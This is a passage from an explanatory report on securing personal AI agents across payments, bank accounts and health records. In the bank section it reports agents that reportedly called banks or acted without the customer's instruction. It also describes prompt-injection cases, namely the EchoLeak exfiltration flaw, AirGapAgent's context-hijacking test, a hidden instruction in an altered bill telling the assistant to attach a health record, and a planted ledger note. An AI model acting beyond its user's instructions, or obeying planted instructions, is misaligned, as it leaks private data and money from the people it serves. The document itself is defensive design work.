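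None of these systems had become the common standard by September 2026. Cohen (2026), in *Meta's Muse Launches as the Biggest Cross-App AI Agent Yet*, reports that Visa's and Mastercard's systems compete with one from American Express, and that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, started a working group on agent authentication in April. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, American Express cardholders can link agents to their cards in the Amex app, see every link and review purchases that are still outstanding. If Ana stops trusting an agent, she can go to the card company instead of relying on the agent's maker to cut it off.

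### The European precedent: dynamic linking

European payment law has tied each approval to a particular payment since September 2019, under a 2018 regulation that supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank must show her the amount and the payee, and her approval must produce a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Payment specialists call this dynamic linking.

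An ordinary login code, such as six digits sent by text message, proves only that the person typing it has Ana's phone. Malware that changes the payee in the background can use those six digits for the altered payment. A dynamically linked code depends on the payment:

code = f(secret key, amount, payee)

Here f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. Suppose Ana approves a €1,400 payment to Daniel, and someone then replaces his account with a thief's. The bank calculates a different code for the altered payment, so it refuses the transfer. Neither the thief nor the agent can calculate a matching code without the key. The gated delete function likewise ties Ana's signature to a fixed list of messages.

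The protection begins when Ana approves the payment. If a forged email has already put the thief's account number into the request and she doesn't notice, the code will be valid for the thief's account. She therefore still needs to see where the account number came from.

The regulation allows exceptions, including for some small payments, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payees on a list the customer has already approved. An agent could use the approved list to pay regular bills while Ana is away, provided adding a payee always requires her approval. American law has no general equivalent, so an American user depends on whatever link the wallet or bank chooses to build.

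### Agents in bank accounts

A wallet can hide the real card number from an agent, but some users have given agents their bank passwords. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major American banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts. Unnamed sources told her that the customers had generally given the agents permission and shared their logins, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the user.

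The second claim is more alarming and has less support. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She added that agents were not hacking or draining accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. The banks also admit that they often can't tell whether an agent is following instructions, so some of the behaviour that looked independent may have been what the customer asked for.

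The banks had begun to restrict agents before the Axios report appeared:

| Firm | Restriction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Customers use the platforms themselves |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' logins | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Citi | No agent logins or transactions | Limited reading through approved providers |
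| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts | Wants a person to authorise money leaving |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Building connections for balances and research |

Schwab still blocks few attempts by AI agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number from major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

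Banks also have commercial reasons for caution. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that banks could lose a cheap source of funding if agents moved customers' idle cash every night to whichever bank pays the most interest. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping service. A ban on outside agents therefore protects the bank from competition as well as customers from bad transfers. The security argument is separate from these commercial interests, and it is strong in the case of shared passwords.

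### Why a separate connection is safer than a password

Giving an agent a bank password has the same drawbacks as giving it an email password. Even if Ana only wants advice on her spending, the password usually also lets the agent add payees, send money and change her contact details.

When an agent has a separate connection, the bank issues a credential for that agent alone, as Google does for Gmail. If the credential covers only reading balances and transactions, the bank's server refuses any transfer the agent requests. The bank can also distinguish the agent's requests from Ana's, which it often can't do when both use her password.

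Users of Muse, for example, can easily confuse the two arrangements. Muse reaches bank data through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that users either give Plaid their bank login or approve access through the bank's own portal. Ana might press the same "connect" button in both cases. If she gives Plaid her login, it holds a password that could be used for much more than reading her data, even if Plaid only reads. The bank can set the limit itself when she approves access through its portal. The connection screen should show her which method she is using, and designers should offer the login method only when the bank has no alternative, if at all.

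Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol. IBTimes UK notes that the protocol can also carry transactions, so the read-only limit will come from the permissions Schwab applies rather than the protocol.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also supports read-only access and considers full access with a customer's login a different category of risk. Read-only access is enough for most budgeting tasks, though it still exposes a great deal, since a list of payments can reveal that someone sees a therapist or has a loan. Without her bank password, Ana's agent can read her account through the bank's connection, find that the rent is due and prepare the details for her to pay in the bank's app. It can also shop without the password, using a card number with its own limits.

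### Who bears the loss

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* warns that customers are very unlikely to recover money lost to an agent's mistake. It argues that, under laws such as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, handing over the login makes the transfer voluntary. The Act's text supports that reasoning in the most common case, but not in several others.

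The Act protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including those made with debit cards. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

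Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker a card and permission to make transfers bears the whole loss if that person exceeds the permission. Ana is in a similar position with her bank if she gives her agent her password to pay a $90 bill and it sends $900, even though she told it to pay only $90.

| What happened | Likely result under the Act |
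|---|---|
| Ana gave the agent her password, and it paid the wrong person | Ana bears the loss |
| She told the bank that the agent's authority had ended, and it made another transfer | Unauthorised |
| A criminal posing as an agent company tricked her into giving her password | Unauthorised |
| A thief stole her password from a genuine agent company and used it | Probably unauthorised, because she never gave the thief access |
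| An agent with a read-only connection found a way to transfer money | Probably unauthorised, because she gave it no means of making transfers |
| She was deceived by a forged email and made the payment herself | Generally not unauthorised, because she initiated it |

The fifth case gives Ana a legal reason as well as a technical one to prefer a read-only connection. Regulation E defines an access device as something that can be used to initiate transfers, so a read-only credential doesn't qualify.

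A customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. If she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it, she is liable for at most $50. After that, her liability can reach $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can also be liable for the full amount of any later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

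Contracts can't remove these protections. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that the terms of Wells Fargo and Citi make customers responsible for mistakes by agents they let into their accounts. If the customer gave the agent her password, such a term largely repeats the Act. But the Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so the same term can't make Ana pay for a transfer by a thief who broke into the agent company. The commentary also bars banks from increasing a customer's liability for carelessness.

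It is less certain how a court would classify the agent. The definition refers to a "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might decide that the agent's company is the person who made the transfer, or that Ana made it herself using the agent as a tool. If she gave the agent her password, she would probably bear the loss either way. Bank of America is working on rules for who pays when an agent makes an unintended payment, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

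Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets her dispute certain errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the underlying card's protections for eligible disputes, so Ana can dispute the charge if the lamp doesn't arrive. Her case is weaker if the agent bought the wrong lamp and she approved it, because the wallet's record includes the item shown on her screen. Even if she didn't approve the purchase, the lawyer Douglas Wood's argument that the agent is an authorised user could count against her.

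Whichever law covers the card or account, Ana may also have a claim against the company that provides the agent, under its terms, or against the person who received the money. Both are slower and less certain than a refund from the bank.

If an agent that has Ana's bank password makes a transfer she didn't want, she should change the password and immediately tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized to use the account. Disconnecting the account in the agent's app doesn't notify the bank. Until she notifies the bank, the agent's next transfer may count under the Act as one she allowed.

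## Health apps: keeping each app's data in its own context

An agent with read-only access to Ana's bank account can't move her money, but it can see a payment to a heart clinic and could reveal it in an email it writes for her. Limits on each account don't control how the agent uses data from several accounts once that data is in the same context. Context isolation addresses this by letting only declared items pass from one app's context to another.

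### Why narrow permissions are not enough

Suppose Ana's agent is allowed to read her health record to prepare her for appointments. It is also allowed to read her email and reply to people she already writes to. She needs both jobs done, so both permissions are justified. Then her manager emails to ask why she missed Tuesday's meeting. The agent has the email and the health record in the same context, and it tries to help by replying that she was seeing a cardiologist.

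This disclosure happened without an attack, but an attacker could cause the same one with a hidden instruction in a forwarded email. A gate that checks only recipients and attachments would let the reply through because the manager is a familiar recipient. Least privilege limits which data the agent can access, and isolation limits how much of that data can be in its context at the same time. If the model that answers Ana's mail never receives her health record, it can't repeat what the record contains.

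When n apps share a context, there are n(n − 1) paths along which data can pass from one app to another. Ana might connect her mail, calendar, bank, a shop, a fitness tracker and her health record. Those six apps give 6 × 5 = 30 paths, and a seventh would add 12 more. Direction matters because data passing from her health record to her mail can disclose a diagnosis, while a stranger's text passing from her mail to the record can affect the medical advice she gets.

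A designer could instead isolate the six apps and allow only two data flows between them. One sends Ana's free times from the calendar to the health context, and the other sends appointment times back to the calendar. Two flows are few enough for someone to examine each one.

The count is only a rough guide to risk, since some of the 30 paths carry nothing sensitive. Crossings can also form a chain, so designers have to check routes with more than one step. If the calendar could pass its entries to the mail context, an appointment could get from Ana's health record through the calendar into her email, even though nobody declared that path.

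Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine, but this doesn't solve the problem. It keeps Ana's data apart from other users' data, but it doesn't separate her mail from her health data.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's email, files and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, an attacker could make Copilot send out sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. SC Media reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* that the data could include chat histories and documents from any of the user's connected Microsoft 365 services.

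Copilot follows strict permissions, but they didn't prevent the leak, because an outsider's email and the user's private files could enter the same context, where the email could affect what Copilot did with the files. The researchers argued in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

According to the security company Field Effect, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. There is no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. Microsoft has since repaired another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, listed as *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

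### What ChatGPT Health kept apart at launch

OpenAI at first kept health data much more isolated. On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health within ChatGPT, initially open to a small group of users. This space kept its conversations, connected apps, files and memories apart from the user's other chats. ChatGPT could use context from those chats in the health space, such as a recent move, but health information never passed back to them.

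Third-party apps were off by default. A user who had already connected an app to ChatGPT had to authorise it again inside Health, as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* explains. The app could then receive relevant parts of the user's health conversation and, if memory was on, relevant information from their memories.

The one-way rule kept a diagnosis out of Ana's ordinary chats, but it gave Health less protection against false or malicious text. If an ordinary chat had included a claim from a stranger's email, that claim could have entered Health as context. Health also supported web search, which can send private details to a search company. A fully isolated health context would need to control both what enters from other chats and what leaves through web search.

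### How the separation loosened

Since July, OpenAI has replaced most of this separation with permissions and checks.

| | January 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in the Health space | In any chat |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in Health | Can personalise other chats |
| Other connected apps | Off in Health until the user allows each one | Usable in the same conversation, with extra checks on sensitive actions |
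| Training on synced records | No | No |
| Training on conversations about them | No | Depends on the user's setting |

The largest change came on 23 July, when OpenAI opened Health to users across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that among people with access to the separate Health space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it. Someone looking for recipes, for example, might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asked first, and the user could allow access once or always.

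On 14 September, OpenAI stopped having ChatGPT ask permission each time it uses health data from new connections. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT now uses the data when relevant and asks only about sensitive actions, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time.

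Both figures show that separation is inconvenient, but not that people want their records available everywhere. A question about a headache counts as a health conversation, although it may not need anyone's medical history. People may also have chosen "always" just to stop the requests. Some users did want a separate space. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, said the only downside of asking ChatGPT about her health had been that those chats were kept alongside her other chats.

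OpenAI changed its rule on training in November. An early-November version of its help page promised that it would not train its foundation models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's training setting. By 25 November, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reported that this now depends on the setting. Someone who connected her records in October because of the earlier promise would have to turn off "Improve the model for everyone" to get the same protection for new conversations.

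OpenAI extended Health to its dots in the same month. El Balad's *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر* gives the example of a dot that suggests a new workout time when a meeting conflicts with the planned one. To do this, the dot has to combine health and calendar data, possibly before the user has asked for anything.

### Judging a flow by its setting

A list of private facts would not tell an agent what to share. Ana's peanut allergy is the right thing to tell a restaurant and the wrong thing to tell her bank. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference by defining privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, describe a flow by these features:

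- the people involved, meaning the sender, the receiver and the person the information is about
- the activity in which the flow takes place
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, such as a promise of confidentiality

An acceptable data flow can become unacceptable when one feature changes, such as the recipient. One of OpenAI's early testers, a programme manager named Blake, used ChatGPT to turn scattered diagnoses, scans and surgery notes into summaries he could share with a physical therapist or trainer. The therapist may well need the surgery notes, but the trainer probably needs only a list of movements to avoid, so an agent that sent both the same summary would tell the trainer too much.

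The rules that protect a record can also change when it moves. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) points out that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their business associates, but not OpenAI. When Ana connects her record to ChatGPT, the copy there loses HIPAA's protection. In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), OpenAI promises not to sell personal data and acknowledges that health-data laws in Washington state and Nevada may apply. But OpenAI can rewrite its own terms, as it did with training, whereas a hospital can't opt out of HIPAA.

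### AirGapAgent

The simplest way to apply contextual integrity is to give a model all the user's data and tell it to share only what is appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues built such an agent and tested it with a third party that sought more data than it should have. In one example, the agent is booking a restaurant table, and the third party claims to need the user's private information because of an alien invasion. They call this context hijacking because the claimed context leads the model to apply different norms.

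Their alternative, AirGapAgent, divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. One model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's data, and selects the items that the task needs.
3. A second model receives only those items and talks to the third party.
4. If the third party asks for something else, the request goes to the user, who alone can change the task.

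The minimiser selects a subset M(U, t) of the user's data U based on the task t, without using the third party's question. However persuasive that question is, the second model can't reveal anything outside M(U, t), because it never receives that data. CaMeL also keeps outside text away from the planning model, but it then tracks each value through the task, while AirGapAgent removes unnecessary data at the start.

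An agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but only 45% after a single hijacking question. Bagdasarian and colleagues report that AirGapAgent protected 97% with only a small loss of usefulness. Protection is still incomplete because the minimiser can misjudge which data a task needs.

The test was simpler than real use because the data was a neat list of facts about invented people, such as a name or a dietary restriction, and the third party could ask only one question. Real health records contain long notes that mix relevant and irrelevant details, which would make minimisation harder. The minimiser also has to process all the user's data, so a malicious document among the user's own files could still manipulate its output.

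These results are for models from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool with an invented emergency. OpenAI has run dedicated tests in which people attack the safeguards around connected health data, but its announcement gives no failure rates. AirGapAgent's main advantage doesn't depend on how good the second model is, because even a badly misled model can't disclose data it doesn't have.

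### Permissions for health records

Health systems offer narrower permissions than Gmail. Many hospitals let patients connect apps through a pair of standards called SMART on FHIR. FHIR divides a medical record into types, such as observations, conditions and prescriptions. SMART adds OAuth scopes that specify a type and the operations allowed on it, using the letters c, r, u, d and s for create, read, update, delete and search.

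| Scope (the second is simplified) | What it permits for one patient |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Reading and searching measurements and test results |
| patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory | The same, for laboratory results only |
| patient/MedicationRequest.rs | Reading and searching prescriptions |
| patient/Appointment.c | Creating an appointment |
| patient/*.cruds | Every operation on every type of record |

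Hospitals don't have to support all of these, and many let patients' apps read records but not change them. The record type also doesn't always show how sensitive a record is. A cholesterol result and an HIV result are both laboratory observations, and a prescription often reveals the condition it treats.

Apple Health separates permission to read from permission to write for each type of data. A running app might write workouts and read heart rate, but access nothing else. iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with ‘ChatGPT Health’* notes that a user could share heart rate or nutrition with ChatGPT while withholding medications, menstrual cycles and sexual activity. Apple also doesn't tell an app whether the user has refused permission to read something. The app finds no data, as if none had been recorded, so it can't infer that the user has something to hide.

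These permissions limit what enters the agent's context but not what the agent does with it afterwards. If Ana lets her agent read her prescriptions, no SMART scope stops it from mentioning one in an email.

### Which health actions need a gate

ChatGPT can't edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health or Health Connect, Google's equivalent on Android, but it can change the list of conditions, medications and family history in the user's own Health profile. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a confirmation appears in the conversation after ChatGPT saves a change, so Ana can spot a mistake only after it has been saved. She can correct the entry in seconds, but if the list wrongly shows that she has stopped taking a blood thinner, later advice could be dangerous.

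Other agents may be able to do more. These are reasonable treatments for a range of actions:

| Action | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a test result | The explanation is wrong | Run, with a link to the original result |
| Record a workout | A false entry, which Ana can delete | Run and log |
| Change the agent's list of her medications | Later advice relies on the error | Run if Ana stated the change herself, otherwise ask |
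| Cancel a specialist appointment | The next one may be months away | User approves |
| Send a message to a doctor | The doctor acts on a false symptom | User approves the text |
| Request a repeat prescription | The wrong drug or dose | User approves both |
| Give a wellness app access to health data | The company keeps a copy | User approves each type of data |
| Change the dose on an insulin pump | Serious injury | Withhold the permission |

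If an agent cancels Ana's appointment, she can book another, but she may lose months of treatment. Designers therefore need to consider how long an action takes to undo as well as whether the software has an undo button.

When ChatGPT shares health data through another app, additional safeguards from OpenAI check whether the disclosure matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. A stricter rule would require confirmation whenever health data goes to a new recipient. It would also show the user the exact text to be sent, because a training plan that rules out high heart rates can reveal a medical condition without naming it.

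### Tasks that need several apps

Fully isolating each app's data would prevent a personal agent from doing some of its most useful tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that users can combine health data with other connected apps in one conversation (*OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). OpenAI's examples include choosing a restaurant that suits an allergy and planning a family weekend around a recent injury. The agent needs only one fact from the health record for each of these tasks.

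A declared crossing can supply that fact. Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a table for dinner:

1. The booking context requests her dietary restrictions, the only health question it is allowed to send.
2. In the health context, a model reads her record and fills in a form with 14 common allergens, each marked yes or no.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer contains nothing else and passes it on.
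4. The booking context receives "peanuts: yes" and finds a suitable restaurant.

A malicious document in the health context could still make the model tick the wrong box on the form, even though the form cannot hold an instruction or a copied diagnosis. A wrong box could harm someone with an allergy, so Ana should see the restrictions before the agent books. The form can also reveal more than the restrictions themselves, since a restaurant that learns she avoids gluten may guess that she has coeliac disease.

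Each crossing between apps takes work to design, and nobody can predict every combination that users will want. If Ana asks for help planning a holiday after surgery, the agent may need her medication schedule, her mobility and the date of her next scan. One solution is to show her the exact items and let her approve a new crossing for that task. Designers should build in the common crossings so that she only has to approve unusual ones.

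Free-text summaries can carry private details and instructions from one context into another. If the health context sent the holiday planner a paragraph about Ana's recovery, the planner would probably do a better job, but the paragraph might include her diagnosis or an instruction from a document in her record. Calendar titles can also reveal private details, though on a smaller scale. Everyone who shares the calendar can see that an entry called "Oncology follow-up" is a cancer appointment, which a title like "Appointment, 10:00 to 10:40" would keep private.

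### How shared memory undoes the separation

An agent can keep its apps in separate contexts and still mix their data through memory. Suppose Ana tells her agent, while discussing a blood test, that she is trying to lower her blood sugar. The agent saves that goal to memory. A month later, in a separate context that includes the saved note, she asks it to draft a cover letter that shows how disciplined she is, and the draft cites her effort to lower her blood sugar.

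OpenAI doesn't create ChatGPT memories directly from synced health records, but if the memory feature is on, conversations that use those records can create memories. This rule doesn't keep health data in its own context, because it depends on where the text came from, and a chat message can reveal as much as a record.

Disconnecting an account also leaves some data behind. OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the user's conversations stays until she deletes those conversations.

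ChatGPT users can restore some of the separation with a project that has project-only memory, which doesn't use or add to memories outside the project. OpenAI suggests one for health conversations. ChatGPT can still use Ana's health records in any other chat, so she would also need to set the Health permission to "Always ask". For a single question, she could use a temporary chat. OpenAI says these chats create no memories and can't use plugins by default, so she would need a personalised one to ask about her records.

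Keeping each person's data separate is also useful. OpenAI intends Health for the user's own records and recommends a separate account or project for anyone else's. If Ana also manages her father's prescriptions, an agent that keeps both people's records in one memory could warn her about an interaction with a drug that only he takes.

A better default would store each memory in the context that produced it and label it with its source. The software could then use a note from a health conversation to answer later health questions, but could use it for a cover letter or a restaurant booking only through a declared crossing between contexts. When Ana disconnects a record, the software could also use the labels to find and delete every memory that came from it.

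## One task through a complete design

Some tasks need email, health data and payments together. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Pay the physiotherapy bill in my inbox if it matches my appointments, and email the clinic a confirmation." The design below is an illustration built from the published mechanisms, not a product. Tests of the separate mechanisms don't show how well they would work together.

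The bill comes from Harbour Physiotherapy, an invented clinic that Ana has paid before. It charges $240 for three sessions in November.

### The seven steps

A proxy run by the agent's maker holds the long-lived credentials for Ana's accounts. For each step, it issues a task token that works only through the proxy. The agent's software must also sign every use of the token with a key that the model can't read.

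| Step | Context | Data in → data out | Scope | Token lifetime | Can Ana undo it? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the plan | Planning | Her request and the tool descriptions → a program and the email's wording | None | No token | Nothing to undo | Software rejects steps that break fixed rules |
| 2. Read the bill | Mail | Emails about physiotherapy bills → clinic, invoice number, dates, amount, account number | Read mail | 5 minutes | Nothing to undo | No free text may leave |
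| 3. Check the sessions | Health | Clinic and dates → "three sessions, dates match" | Read appointments | 5 minutes | Nothing to undo | Only a count and a yes or no may leave |
| 4. Check the payee | Bank records | Clinic, invoice number, account number → "saved account, no earlier payment" | Read payees and payments | 5 minutes | Nothing to undo | A new account or an earlier payment ends the task |
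| 5. Ask Ana | Approval screen, no model | Exact payment and email → her signed approval | None | Approval works once, within 30 minutes | Yes, until step 6 | Ana approves payee, amount and email text |
| 6. Pay | Payment | Approved payment → the bank's receipt | One payment of $240 to this account | 5 minutes, one use | Not alone | The bank compares the payment with her signed approval |
| 7. Confirm | Sending | Approved email and receipt → email to the clinic | Send mail | 5 minutes | No | Recipient and text must match, and the bank must have confirmed payment |

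The plan branches because the agent should pay only if the dates match. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such a task data dependent, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. Step 2 uses a quarantined model, as do CaMeL and the paper's own system, FIDES. Step 3 doesn't need a model if the health record stores appointments as dates, since ordinary code can compare them with the bill.

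Ana's diagnosis, treatment notes and other appointments therefore stay in the health context. But even a yes or no can reveal something. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of action. Here, anyone who shares Ana's bank account could infer from the payment that she attended the sessions.

At step 5, her phone shows her request and these details:

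- Pay Harbour Physiotherapy $240, to the account ending 4416 that you paid in October.
- The bill is invoice 1182, for three sessions. The dates match your appointments.
- After payment, email the clinic's address in your contacts: "I have paid invoice 1182 for $240. Ana."

The planning model wrote the email before the bill was opened, leaving blanks for the invoice number and amount, so nothing in the bill or the health record can add a sentence to it.

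Two of the scopes in the table are narrower than most services offer. A Gmail token with read access covers the whole mailbox, so the proxy has to restrict the agent to physiotherapy bills. Step 6 needs a bank that accepts permission for a single payment, and many American banks don't let agents pay at all. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) describes a British test of a similar permission, in which an agent bought nine small pizzas under a Lloyds Bank mandate that capped its spending per transaction and per month. The agent received no account security details. If Ana's bank offers nothing similar, she can make the payment in the bank's own app, and the agent can send the confirmation once the payment appears.

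### A bill with hidden instructions and a false account number

A thief breaks into the clinic's email and alters Ana's bill before it goes out. He replaces the account number with his own and hides an instruction for the assistant to attach her health record to its reply.

The hidden paragraph reaches only the model in step 2, which has no tools, no health record and no free-text field to fill in. The program from step 1 has no line of code that sends a record to anyone.

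The false account number gets further because it has the right format, so it passes step 2. The thief left the real dates in place, so the bill also passes step 3. Step 4 catches it because Ana paid a different account in October. The agent stops and shows her both numbers. She should then call the clinic on a number she already has, not one printed on the bill. If the clinic really has changed banks, she saves the new account herself and starts the task again.

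Her first bill from a clinic can't be checked against a saved account, so she has to approve a new payee, and she may approve the thief's account. A changed amount is also hard to catch. A $340 bill with the correct account passes every automatic check, because her appointments show how often she went but not what the clinic agreed to charge. The money still goes to the clinic, which can refund it.

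### The wrong invoice

Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy. Suppose October's bill, for two sessions at $160, is still in the inbox, and the model picks it instead of November's.

The date check doesn't help, since Ana did attend both October sessions. Step 4 finds an earlier payment with the same invoice number and ends the task. But if she paid October's bill in cash, there is no bank record for step 4 to find, and she would have to notice the invoice number and the lower amount on the approval screen. Approving the payment could also weaken a later complaint. Media Drum World gives shoppers a similar warning about accepting a wrong order.

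If the model instead picked a bill for her father's treatment at the same clinic, step 3 would normally stop it because the dates would differ. The wrong bill would get through if she and her father went on the same days for the same number of sessions.

### A stolen token

A thief who copies one of the task tokens can't use it without the signing key. If he has also taken over the agent's software, he can use the token and the key, but only through the proxy and for at most five minutes. The token from step 2 lets him read physiotherapy bills, and the one from step 6 lets him pay Ana's bill once. Card credentials can be restricted in a similar way. The Next Web reports that the credentials Visa supplies for ChatGPT are bound to a specific agent.

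The most damaging theft is from the proxy. A thief who copies Ana's long-lived Gmail credentials from the proxy can bypass every limit on her mail until someone revokes those credentials. He still can't make a payment in step 6, as long as the bank itself checks the signature from Ana's phone.

### If one control is missing

The next table removes one control at a time and leaves the others in place.

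| Control removed | Altered bill | October's bill | Stolen task token and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Hidden text can add steps, such as a search for password resets, but the gate still checks outgoing email and payments | No change | No change |
| Separate contexts | The model that reads the hidden text also has her health record, and only the form and fixed wording keep the record in | No change | No change |
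| Narrow, expiring tokens | No change | No change | The thief can read all her mail and write to anyone until someone revokes access |
| Payee check and approval | The thief receives $240 | Ana pays twice | The thief can pay the clinic without her approval |

If either the fixed plan or the separate contexts fail, the other still gives some protection against hidden instructions. Neither prevents a payment to the wrong account, which is the most likely way for Ana to lose money. The narrow tokens don't help with the first two faults. In the third, the approval still protects the payment, but only the narrow tokens keep the thief from reading all her mail and writing to anyone.

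The separate contexts are still useful when the plan is fixed, because a fixed plan mainly controls which actions run. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) likewise places CaMeL among defences that focus on the integrity of an agent's actions, and treats confidentiality as a separate problem. CaMeL's tags do record who may read each value, but someone has to set them correctly.

### What the design costs

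If nothing goes wrong, Ana answers one request. An agent that asked about every tool call would interrupt her five times, for her mail, appointments, bank records, payment and confirmation.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose counting these interruptions when comparing designs, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. One of their measures is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions each. They argue that earlier tests were unfair to secure designs because those tests compared secure agents that could never ask for help with undefended agents whose every action counted as approved. On AgentDojo, basic tracking of where data came from reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed.

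Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent asks one question instead of ten. This would be a poor way to handle bills, because if Ana vouched for the altered bill, the agent would also trust the hidden paragraph and the thief's account number.

The design needn't increase the number of model calls. It uses two, one to write the plan and one to read the bill, while an ordinary agent calls its model again after each of the five tool results. The planning call is long, however, because it must include descriptions of every tool, and it must be repeated if the plan is rejected. If the mail, health and bank services each checked the request themselves, as in PAuth, they would add three translations, which would cost at most about 11 cents in total at the prices Sharma and colleagues reported.

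The larger cost is in requests the design must refuse or send back to Ana:

- "Pay any bills that arrive while I'm away." Nobody is there to approve step 5, so this needs limits that she has set beforehand.
- "Do whatever the clinic's email asks." The planner can't write the steps without reading the email.
- "Pay whatever my insurer hasn't covered." The forms have no field for insurance.
- "Tell the clinic how my knee is doing." That would carry free text out of the health context, so she has to write or approve it herself.

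Kolluri and colleagues cite drops of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks when strict policies apply and nobody can approve exceptions. Much of that loss comes from the policies. Costa and colleagues found that hiding data from the planner reduced usefulness by only 6.3% when FIDES's policy checks were switched off. Designers can therefore recover many refused tasks by improving the rules and asking a few well-chosen questions.

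### How it compares with published guidance

Three organisations published advice on securing agents in the summer of 2026. In June, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, released a brief titled *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft published recommendations on least privilege in July. In August, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* set out a reference design for Cloudflare.

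All three enforce permissions outside the model. Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." All three also favour narrow, temporary access and human approval for high-impact actions rather than for every step. The Forum warns that approvals users click through may create an illusion of oversight.

Microsoft and Silverlock differ on what should happen when a task needs more access than expected. Microsoft recommends raising privileges temporarily, after an extra approval if the action is serious, and automatically returning them to the minimum when the work ends. Silverlock's model never widens a task's permissions. Anything outside the original limit needs a new task, and even a person can't restore access that the current task has lost. The illustrated design follows Silverlock when the account number is new. Starting again takes Ana a few extra minutes,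 but it gives her a reason to call the clinic before she decides.

Silverlock also has a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which removes certain capabilities from an agent before releasing private data to the model. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night. Once it has collected the report, it loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support. The agent then reads a note planted in a ledger, with instructions to attach the account history to a support case. The request fails, although the task's original permissions allowed support cases. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team in a fixed format with no free text.

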